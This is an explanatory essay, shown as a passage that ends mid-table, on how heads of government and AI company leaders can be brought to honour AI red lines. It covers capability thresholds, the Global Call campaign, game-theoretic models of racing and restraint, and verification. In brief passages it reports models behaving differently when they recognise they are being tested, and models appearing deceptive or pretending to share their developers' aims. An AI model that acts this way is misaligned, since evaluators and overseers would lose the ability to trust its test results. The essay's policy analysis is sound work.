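# How heads of government and AI company leaders can be brought to act on AI red lines

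## What AI red lines are and what honouring one requires of a leader

An AI red line is an agreed limit on an AI system's behaviour, capabilities or uses. Crossing it should bring a strong response, up to halting a project. Governments can set red lines by treaty or law, and companies can adopt them as policy. Most of the current debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China, so only a few people can stop one. They are the chief executives of those companies and the heads of state or government with power over them.

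Agreeing to a red line requires little of a head of government or an AI company leader, but honouring it may mean shelving a finished model, on evidence that the leader's own advisers dispute, while competitors carry on with theirs.

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by nine members of its expert council on AI, also divides them into uses and behaviours. It helps to treat limits on capability as a third type.

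A limit on use restricts what people may do with AI. The standard example is keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons under human control, which the American and Chinese heads of state agreed to in 2024. Campaigners want a similar limit on weapons that pick their own targets. At a New York forum co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute in September 2026, ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty, according to the institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

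A limit on behaviour applies to an AI system whatever its user wants. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) must not break into other people's computers, even when doing so would help it finish a legitimate job.

A limit on capability concerns what a model could do if somebody tried, even if nobody ever has. One example is a ban on releasing any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The Global Call's organisers classify such limits as limits on behaviour, along with a ban on developing systems that nobody could shut down immediately after losing control of them.

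The types of red line differ in when the evidence arrives. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that testers can check a capability before release, whereas a regulator can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it. A leader enforcing a use ban is therefore punishing something that happened, while enforcing a capability limit means stopping a project, with losses that are easy to see, to prevent a harm that may never come. Behaviour limits fall somewhere between, since developers can build in safeguards and test them, but some violations will appear only after release. Capability limits are probably the hardest to honour, but when a harm is irreversible, a penalty afterwards does little good, so the limit has to apply in advance.

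### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability limit needs a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which a developer or government has said it will act. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure if a model reaches a specified threshold.

A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, whose author had helped develop the idea the year before, works through one such promise in detail. The threshold, which the primer calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise an attacker so well that he has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The notes give rough figures: the attacker has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. If a model crosses this threshold, the developer may deploy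 it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy, so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

The appeal is partly political, because people who disagree about when, or whether, this ability will arrive can sign the same promise. It requires little of sceptics beyond running tests. Leading companies pledged at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds of this kind, and several have included them in published safety frameworks.

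An if-then commitment is looser than a red line in the Global Call's sense, because a developer may cross the threshold as long as the safeguards are ready. Under the Seoul pledge, severe risks are likewise intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". But an if-then commitment also specifies what to do when the threshold is reached, whereas a bare prohibition on dangerous capabilities gives a leader grounds for alarm without a specific action to take.

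The primer acknowledges that tests will probably never rule out a dangerous ability in a model, and that voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. It also allows for escape clauses, under which a company may drop its commitments if a developer outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. Such a clause makes the promise close to a conditional commitment, which holds only if named rivals also restrain themselves. The clause is reasonable for a company that fears handing the lead to a careless developer. But the decision to invoke it depends partly on the chief executive's estimate of a competitor's progress, which she has a strong incentive to overestimate.

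### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to turn such limits into an international agreement began on 22 September 2025, when the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at the United Nations. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ran it. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), their launch statement, listed more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's head of information security. Leaders who could order a government or company to honour a red line are harder to find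 among them. The heads of state whom the organisers advertise have left office, and the signatories they list from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are scientists and a security chief.

The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines and have them in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The next steps the organisers list for the same date are more modest. States could initiate a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing states could start the negotiations themselves.

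Neither version of the deadline looks close to being met. In his speech to the General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That same week, 21 leaders of other countries, at first count in Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, almost eleven months past the campaign's deadline, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

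The organisers chose not to endorse any particular red line. They offer examples and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. This surely helped to gather signatures from people who would have quarrelled over wording, and it delayed the objection that nobody can yet specify such limits well. But it also left the Global Call too unspecific for any leader to break.

Workshops have narrowed the subject matter somewhat. The campaign held six in five countries over six months, and its organisers report that the same six domains came up every time:

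- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

They describe these results as independent of one another, which overstates their independence, since one campaign convened all six events. A related session in London in December 2025 brought together 76 experts from 16 countries and produced a slightly different list. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* says that participants treated manipulation and children's safety as one domain and added two more: AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. It also says that not all participants agreed on the specific red lines under discussion. People seem to agree much more readily on which dangers deserve a limit than on where to set it.

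### What national law already forbids

Negotiators could build on any similar bans that governments had already written at home. Schwab and colleagues looked for such bans in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. They counted guidance, strategies and unpassed bills as well as laws in force, and found 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome, whatever its cause. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities.

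The international debate focuses more on capabilities that developers would have to show their models lack. The twenty jurisdictions offer almost no precedent for restricting the most serious of these. Between them, they have one prohibition on help with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capability. They cover loss of control more fully, but in four incompatible ways. Emirati ethics documents say AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, a New South Wales assessment framework calls for kill switches and limits on self-replication, Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice sets out when developers should not proceed. No prohibition in the collection states a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

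About 56 percent of the prohibitions also don't specify who would detect a breach. When a text does provide for detection, it most often relies on the regulated party to monitor itself. The absolute bans, which look most like red lines, lack detection provisions most often, with 27 of 39 containing none.

Some of this follows from the sample. Schwab and colleagues left out the United States and China, where developers set the capabilities of frontier models. They also excluded defence and national security everywhere, where a state might well keep its rules on weapons. One of the five authors also works for The Future Society, a co-organiser of the Global Call. Still, the count is based on the texts of the instruments, and Schwab and colleagues attribute the pattern to bans clustering where they could be added to existing criminal or online-safety law.

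### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a company has made the weapons commitment described above and its testers have just finished testing a new model. The decisive experiment would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody can run it. The testers have instead used a set of questions about laboratory work, and the model has outscored the specialists. A poor score would have been reassuring, but a good one is hard to interpret because the questions are easier than the real task and the model may have memorised similar ones in training. The model may also be more capable than it appears, if the testers prompted it badly or if it behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Participants at the London session said advanced systems had already behaved differently for that reason. The testers therefore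 write that they can no longer rule out the capability, and the matter can stall with a request for more tests.

Whether "cannot rule it out" counts as a crossing depends on who carries the burden of proof. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by Chinese, American and other scientists, puts the burden on the developer, who should show convincingly that the model will not cross the line. In our imaginary company, though, the people who interpret the threshold are colleagues of those who wrote it and those who ran the test. Such self-assessment is normal, and 90 of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues collected provide for it. A manager can end the process here without lying, by reading "substantial chance" so strictly that the test result does not meet it.

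If the finding survives, it reaches the chief executive. She has a launch date, but the safeguards are not ready, and she has heard a rumour that a competitor will release something similar within weeks. She cannot see the competitor's test results. She could delay until the safeguards are ready, invoke the escape clause, or release the model with partial safeguards and call them adequate. Her board may hear of the choice, but it is unlikely to insist on a stop if it has never discussed what one would involve.

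The government may never learn of a worrying score. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the twenty jurisdictions require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample currently has a binding duty to report even serious incidents, and a worrying score that has harmed nobody does not count as an incident.

If the company volunteers the result to a national AI safety institute, the institute's staff will fully understand it but have no power to order a response. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, and only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's institute, among the most active, has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Its officials have to persuade a minister, who has to persuade the head of government.

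By the time the file reaches the head of government, some adviser will have attached a memo arguing against the red line on national security grounds. Participants in London expected governments and companies to make this argument, claiming that winning the race is in everyone's interest. The head of government will also want to know under what law he can halt a private project, what exactly he would be ordering, and whether a foreign laboratory is about to pass the same point. If nobody has an answer ready, he will naturally commission a review. Very likely, nobody will face any immediate consequences, because the public never learned of the test and any harm may come years later, under another leader.

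### Four conditions, and who can affect them

Those failures have four causes, which give four conditions for a leader to act. First, the leader must know that a model has crossed the line, which requires a test that can show it and a way for the result to reach the leader. Second, the leader must trust that rivals face the same limit, which requires some form of verification, meaning checks by others that each party is keeping the agreement. Third, the leader must have the authority to order a stop and a plan drawn up before the crisis. Fourth, the leader must face consequences for doing nothing.

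None of these conditions is strictly necessary, since a leader of strong conviction might halt a project alone, on thin evidence and without outside pressure. But a red line that works only under such a leader depends on who happens to hold the job. The conditions also depend on one another. Outsiders cannot punish inaction they never hear about, and a chief executive who cannot check on a competitor has an excuse that most boards will accept.

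Many actors can raise the price of inaction. Far fewer can do much about trust between rivals.

| Actor | Conditions it can affect | How |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Knowledge, trust in rivals | Test models before release, and run the same tests on competing companies |
| Boards | Authority and plan, price | Approve a plan for stopping in advance, and dismiss a chief executive who ignores it |
| Staff | Knowledge, price | Report a crossing that managers play down, protest, or resign |
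| Investors | Price | Make money depend on keeping commitments, or reward speed instead |
| Legislators | Knowledge, authority and plan, price | Require disclosure, grant powers to halt a project, set penalties |
| Courts | Authority and plan, price | Enforce duties, award damages, apply existing weapons treaties to AI |
| Allied states | Trust in rivals, price | Adopt the same limit together, check one another, shut violators out of markets |
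| Scientific panels | Knowledge | Settle what counts as a crossing before one happens |
| Media | Knowledge, price | Publish test results and broken promises |
| Campaigners | Price | Get leaders to commit in public, and keep the commitment in view |

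## The theory of when leaders keep promises of restraint

Of the four conditions, trust between rivals is the one the fewest actors can bring about, and its theory is the most developed. Game theorists model two rivals, which can be companies or governments. Each either restrains itself, by staying behind an agreed red line, or races. The theorists assign a payoff to each combination of choices, then work out what a self-interested leader would choose.

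### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The table gives one leader's payoffs in two such games. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| The leader races, the rival restrains | 5 | 3 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The leader restrains, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader whose rival holds back gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, she gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better whatever she expects the rival to do. If she thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, on average, and holding back is worth 3p, so racing is ahead by 1 + p. Both leaders therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Trust makes matters worse, because the advantage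 of racing grows as a leader becomes surer that her rival will hold back.

In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, perhaps because a lone racer can cause a disaster that ruins her too. Racing is now worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and restraint is worth 4p. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 1 + 2p, or p ≥ 0.5, so a leader should restrain if she thinks her rival is at least 50 percent likely to do so, and race otherwise. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, because neither leader gains by changing course alone.

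That threshold applies to a single rival. If restraint fails for everyone when any one rival races, a leader with five rivals who decide independently must think each of them about 87 percent likely to show restraint, since 0.87 to the fifth power is roughly 0.5.

### Which game describes AI

News coverage such as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places the companies in the first game, but chief executives' statements fit either game. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, infer from this and a similar answer by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But leaders in both games prefer joint restraint to joint racing,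 so leaders in either could give that answer. Knowing whether a chief executive would keep to the pause if she could restart in secret would better distinguish the two games.

Scholars of treaties had the same difficulty. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, complained that they had no guidance on how to assign preferences to states, so most of their argument went into choosing which game to model.

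For AI, much depends on who would suffer from a disaster and whether a leader's own racing makes it more likely. The earlier prisoner's dilemma can include this danger by subtracting an expected loss D from both leaders' payoffs whenever at least one of them races. If the rival is restrained, racing now earns 5 − D and restraint still earns 3, so restraint is better once D exceeds 2. If the rival races, racing earns 1 − D and restraint earns −D, so racing is better by 1 however large D is, because the leader bears the same expected loss either way. A large enough shared danger therefore turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which restraint is the better choice if p, the chance that the rival is restrained, is at least 1/(D − 1). That threshold is 50 percent when D is 3 and 10 percent when D is 11.

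*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same cancellation to argue that racing stays rational even when its expected result is negative. In the simple game above, this holds only if a leader expects her rival to race whatever she does and her own racing adds little to the danger. If a second racer raises the expected loss by more than 1, restraint is better even against a racing rival.

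Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a fuller version for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assume that a pause is entirely safe and that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states think the harm from losing control would be small compared with the gain from winning, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If the perceived harm is greater, they are in an assurance game, and if it is very high, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm is rising, but they rely heavily on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what heads of government believe. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has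 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1, because haste adds to several catastrophic risks. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint, because a lead may not bring lasting dominance if rivals can steal the model or sabotage the project. Racing is then no better or worse than restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, so a leader with any doubt about the rival does better to race. For a leader with some doubt, restraint can be the better choice only if racing alone has a lower payoff than joint restraint.

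The dilemma may be too hopeful a starting point. In the one-round game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers get 2 each and two safe ones get 1 each, so they have no reason to want joint restraint. They gain a reason only from the risk of disaster that builds up over the whole race. Over that race, two safe developers expect 59 in total, while two unsafe ones expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so joint safety is better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent.

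*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model. Two firms choose how fast to develop, up to a top speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and the firms can prevent this by pacing, which means slowing down so that safety research can keep up. Permanent pacing is not an equilibrium if a summary measure of the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), and permanent racing is not an equilibrium if the measure is above (1 − g)α. Between these thresholds, either can be an equilibrium.

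With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, close to the upper cutoff, a firm with a small lead would earn only 1.5 percent less by slowing down alone for a while than by racing at once, but that is enough to keep it racing. Both cutoffs fall as safety research speeds up, so funding it makes restraint easier to sustain as well as making models safer.

In all of these models, a leader's own estimate of the danger determines which game she is in, and two rivals may estimate it differently. If she sees an assurance game but her rival sees a prisoner's dilemma, she should expect the rival to race and will then race herself. Alarming evidence that convinces only one side may therefore not stop either of them from racing, which is a reason to have scientists from rival countries assess it together.

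### Repetition, detection and a lasting lead

Rivals who play a prisoner's dilemma only once have no reason to restrain themselves. If they play repeatedly, each can threaten to answer cheating with racing. The threat works better the more a leader cares about later rounds, which is measured by the discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.8, a payoff in the next round counts 80 percent as much as the same payoff now. δ also accounts for the chance that the game will end or the leader will leave office before the next round.

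Suppose that a rival discovers cheating after k rounds and then races permanently. A leader who keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A cheater gets 5 for k rounds and 1 from then on, worth (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

δ must be at least 0.50 if detection takes one round, 0.71 if it takes two, and 0.79 if it takes three. The formula also gives the slowest detection that still deters. If a round lasts three months, and there is a one in ten chance each quarter that the leader will lose her job or the race will end, δ can be at most 0.9. Inspectors then have at most six quarters to catch a cheat.

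The calculation makes several assumptions that AI may break:

- *The game has no known end.* If both sides know which round will be the last, they will race in it, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the agreement unravels from the end. A leader who believes that the first superintelligence will settle the contest may see things this way.
- *The threat is believable.* Permanent racing costs the punisher too, since she gets 1 a round when she could forgive and go back to 3. If racing risks disaster, she has even more reason to forgive, and a cheater may count on it.
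- *Detection makes no mistakes.* If inspectors wrongly report cheating in 5 percent of rounds, two honest rivals will on average be racing after twenty.
- *Cheating brings no lasting advantage.* After detection, the cheater is back to the same payoff of 1 as everyone else.

The last assumption is probably the weakest for AI. A few months of secret training produce a model that the cheater keeps after discovery and can use to help build the next one. If the cheater gets L in each round after detection, the requirement becomes δᵏ ≥ 2/(5 − L).

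| Rounds until detection | Needed δ if L = 1 | If L = 2 | If L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | impossible |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | impossible |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.87 | impossible |

If the lead gained by cheating is worth as much as joint restraint, no amount of patience is enough to keep the parties from cheating, even if detection takes a single round. Later punishment cannot sustain such an agreement, so the parties would have to prevent cheating or catch it before it yields a usable model.

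The same problem appears in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model when firms can see each other's models only after release. A cheating firm builds up a lead during the delay and keeps it, so at moderate levels of danger, pacing collapses if the delay exceeds a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access to a company's systems and staff is similar to an employee's.

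Detection also has to get faster as a pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives an example in which two countries pause for three years, with one six months behind the other and computing power doubling every six months. If the country behind secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After a year of honest pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, even though the gap between their models had not changed. Faster detection costs more, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

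The pattern in Gan's example is more believable than the dates, because Gan had no evidence on which to base the national payoffs. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, even though in the same example a leader who waited out all three years would still reach the most advanced level of AI first.

Gan also finds that, at the outset, a 32 percent chance of inspections catching a cheat in time is enough to deter, because a country caught cheating loses so much. But a country that cheated anyway would get away with it 68 percent of the time, and most governments would want better odds if survival were at stake.

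Faster detection doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible, and each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection reduces the loss from waiting for confirmation. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, though still faster detection restores it.

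The prospect of a long relationship can also make agreement harder to reach. Fearon points out that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that each has more reason to hold out for better terms if those terms will last. The Global Call left its definitions to negotiators, so this bargaining is still to come.

### Conditional commitments

Suppose a leader commits to restrain herself if, and only if, her rival does. The rival can no longer race while she holds back, so he must choose between joint restraint and joint racing. Joint restraint gives him a payoff of 3 rather than 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 4 rather than 1 in the assurance game, so he restrains himself in both. The promise also protects the leader from being the only one to hold back.

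A leader who promises restraint on the condition that her rival also shows it must make him believe her. In the assurance game, she wants to show restraint if he does, so each side only needs to see what the other is doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, she would rather break her promise for the payoff of 5, so something outside the promise has to stop her. Conditional commitments can therefore help rivals trust each other, but they depend on verification that the condition holds and, in a prisoner's dilemma, on some penalty for breaking the promise.

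Conditional commitments can fail even among sincere leaders, because each may wait for the others to go first. They also have the same weakness as escape clauses, since a leader looking for a way out can exaggerate a competitor's progress. Antitrust law is another obstacle between American companies, because a promise to hold back a product if competitors do the same looks much like a cartel. An article in Lawfare makes this objection and quotes Anthropic's view that a pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A pause looks more like an illegal agreement the more carefully competitors work out those terms together.

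### Tying hands and paying in advance

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a promise believable. She can tie her hands, by arranging to suffer later if she breaks her word, or she can sink costs, by paying for something expensive now, as when a government mobilises troops.

The usual way to tie hands is to promise in public and so create an audience cost, the support or standing that a leader loses by breaking a promise or backing down from a threat. Suppose a leader promises to restrain for as long as her rival does, and would lose A by breaking that promise. Racing against a restrained rival is now worth 5 − A to her. If A is more than 2, she prefers to keep her word, and the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. If A is 3, she should restrain if she thinks the rival is at least 50 percent likely to do so, as in the original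 assurance game. The rival must face an audience cost too, because if he loses nothing by breaking his promise, he will race, and so will she.

Audience costs penalize leaders for failing to act on a promise. They don't work if nobody learns of the breach, or if the leader can redefine the promise afterward. Voters and shareholders may also mind falling behind a competitor more than they mind a broken promise, in which case they will punish restraint. Survey experiments can test which they mind more. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises a strategic risk with American promises on the use of powerful AI. Once others know that a government can bind itself, they may pressure it to do so on their terms.

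Sinking costs is supposed to win rivals' trust by showing that a leader is sincere. A company might pay for inspectors, or a government might build facilities for checking other countries' chips. But after spending the money, the leader faces the same temptation as before. The payment helps only if an insincere leader would not have made it, and with the payoffs used here, he would. A sincere leader, who has assurance-game payoffs, gains 3 from being trusted, because both sides then show restraint (worth 4) instead of racing (worth 1). An insincere leader, who has dilemma payoffs, gains 4, because he can race against a trusting rival. If the payoffs are in the same units, the insincere leader will match any sum that the sincere leader is willing to pay.

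The payment must therefore cost an honest leader less than a dishonest one. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two mechanisms to Fearon's. One of them, reducible costs, meets this condition because the leader pays in advance and partly recovers the payment by following through. A company could post a large bond and get it back at the end of the pause. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. Paying for inspectors can also work regardless of the expense, because the inspectors may find out whether the company is cheating.

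### Automatic triggers and delegation

An automatic trigger is a rule under which a measure takes effect unless someone acts to stop it. A company could decide, for example, that a certain test result suspends a model's release until the board votes to resume. The leader agrees to the rule before she has a model at stake, and if the result occurs, she has to override the rule visibly to go ahead. The trigger mainly helps meet the condition of authority and a plan. It also gives inaction a greater downside, because the release stays suspended if the leader does nothing.

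Triggers also shorten the delay between discovering a cheat and responding. In Gan's example, a one-month delay cuts the life of the agreement from about 19 months to 15, and a two-month delay cuts it to 11.

A trigger is only as reliable as its test, and developers who know the test can train models to stay just under the limit. A limit set at the dangerous capability itself may come too late, so the Carnegie primer recommends a buffer, meaning that the measure takes effect when tests suggest the capability is near. But a wide buffer produces false alarms, and after a few, managers will get used to overriding the rule. False alarms matter most if the trigger is for retaliation, because an unnecessary return to racing may end the agreement, whereas a needless pause only delays progress by some weeks. A leader who can adopt a trigger can usually also repeal it.

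Delegation goes further by giving the decision to a body that the leader does not control. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a scheme in which several developers sign agreements with the same outside auditor, who tests all their frontier models. If any model fails, all the developers pause certain work. The scheme combines a trigger with delegation and helps meet three conditions: the auditor knows the results, no company has to take a competitor's word, and the response is settled in advance. But because each company knows that a competitor's failure will pause some of its own work, American law may treat the scheme as competitors jointly restricting output. Legislators could remove this obstacle by making the pause a legal requirement.

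Governments are more reluctant to give up their freedom to decide. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers letting a council of experts decide when an international limit on AI training could be relaxed. States might weigh the risks differently from the council, for example by giving more weight to unemployment than to loss of control, and might not sign if they could be overruled. Finke suggests a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

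The right to withdraw makes signing easier, but it lets the leader take back the final decision. A delegated body can also fail unnoticed if the leader appoints its members, sets its budget or decides what it may see. But such a body can help a leader who wants to stop and fears being blamed, because she can say that the decision was not hers.

### Do states break agreements because they can't comply or because they won't?

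All these devices assume that leaders break promises because they benefit from doing so. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues instead that states mostly comply with treaties, and that when they fall short, the usual reasons are ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes beyond their control. If so, clearer rules and technical help will improve compliance more than punishment will. The paper adds that a treaty doesn't need perfect compliance, only as much as its members find acceptable given what it is meant to protect.

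The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that the good record of compliance proves little. States mostly sign treaties that ask for only modest changes from what they would have done anyway, and such treaties need hardly any enforcement. Deep agreements, which require large changes, bring larger gains but also a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishment.

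The repeated game shows why. If negotiators halve the depth of an agreement, each side gains half as much from the other's restraint, 2 instead of 4. But each side may lose only a quarter as much from its own restraint, 0.5 instead of 2, because a leader gives up her least valuable projects first. In that case, cheating yields 3 and joint restraint yields 2.5. The requirement falls from δᵏ ≥ 0.5 to δᵏ ≥ 0.25, and with detection after three rounds, the minimum δ falls from 0.79 to 0.63. A shallow agreement can therefore survive with impatient leaders and slow inspectors, but its survival is little evidence that a deep one would survive.

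Chayes and Chayes's argument fits part of the AI problem well. A minister who has no legal power to halt a project lacks capacity, and one who cannot tell whether a test result counts as a crossing lacks clarity. Threatening them won't fix either problem. But a capability limit requires a company to give up a lot only once it has a finished model to shelve, so years of compliance before that point are weak evidence about what the company will do after it.

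Negotiators may also leave a threshold vague on purpose, because their leaders want room to interpret it later. It therefore makes sense to start with precise thresholds, shared tests and legal powers, which are useful under both theories and leave leaders fewer innocent excuses. The case for punishment looks stronger for limits on the most dangerous capabilities. An acceptable level of compliance is a sensible standard where small breaches do little harm, but a single breach of one of these limits could do irreversible harm.

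### When a crossing has no consequences

Campaigners worry that every red line leaders ignore makes the next one weaker. The assurance game shows how this could happen, because each side's restraint depends on what it expects of the other. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a leader is serious about red lines and will restrain herself, and expects her to race if she is not. A serious leader lets 30 percent of crossings pass, because the evidence is sometimes unclear, and an unserious one lets 90 percent pass. After one ignored crossing, the rival should lower his estimate from 60 percent to 33 percent, which is below the 50 percent at which restraint is his better choice. After a second, his estimate should be 14 percent. The company's staff and the public may reason in the same way, and stop protesting about lines they no longer expect anyone to defend.

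The effect depends on how clearly the line was crossed. If the evidence was so weak that serious and unserious leaders would have been equally likely to ignore it, the estimate should stay at 60 percent. Vague red lines are therefore harder to discredit than precise ones, though they are also easier to evade.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers promises that were never made. It lists signs that might have seemed good reasons to stop if someone had written them down in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since shown all of these signs or come close, and the post argues that companies should pause as if they had promised to. Because nobody made those promises, the list is not evidence that breaking a promise weakens later ones. Some of the signs may also have turned out less dangerous than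 they would have seemed in 2020. The list does illustrate how easily people get used to each step when no one has said in advance which step is too far.

A leader can prevent this kind of erosion without halting a project. In the example above, the rival lowers his estimate because nothing at all happened after the crossing. A delayed release, a fine or a public finding of breach would be evidence that the leader is serious, provided that an unserious leader would seldom go even that far.

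## Experiments on public promises, danger thresholds and advice to officials

The models of restraint depend on quantities that their builders had to assume, such as how much support a leader loses by breaking her word. Experimenters have tried to measure some of these quantities. Their subjects are mostly voters, students and local officials, and their scenarios are mostly about wars or the climate, so the results apply to AI only indirectly.

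### What a broken promise costs

Historians can't easily measure audience costs, the public support leaders lose by backing down from a threat, because leaders who expect to lose a lot of support will avoid making the threat. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by using a hypothetical crisis. He told more than a thousand American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to send troops and then did nothing. The United States stayed out in both versions, so any difference in approval was due to the empty threat. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president had made the threat, and the gap was larger when he had escalated further before backing down. When asked for their reasons, 72 percent of respondents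 attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested both promises to act, such as threats, and promises to hold back, such as the one a company makes when it adopts a red line. They recruited 2,226 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and gave each of them one of six versions of a similar crisis.

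| What the president said | What he did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| We will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| We will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| We will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| We will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% |
| We will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | 29% |
| We will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

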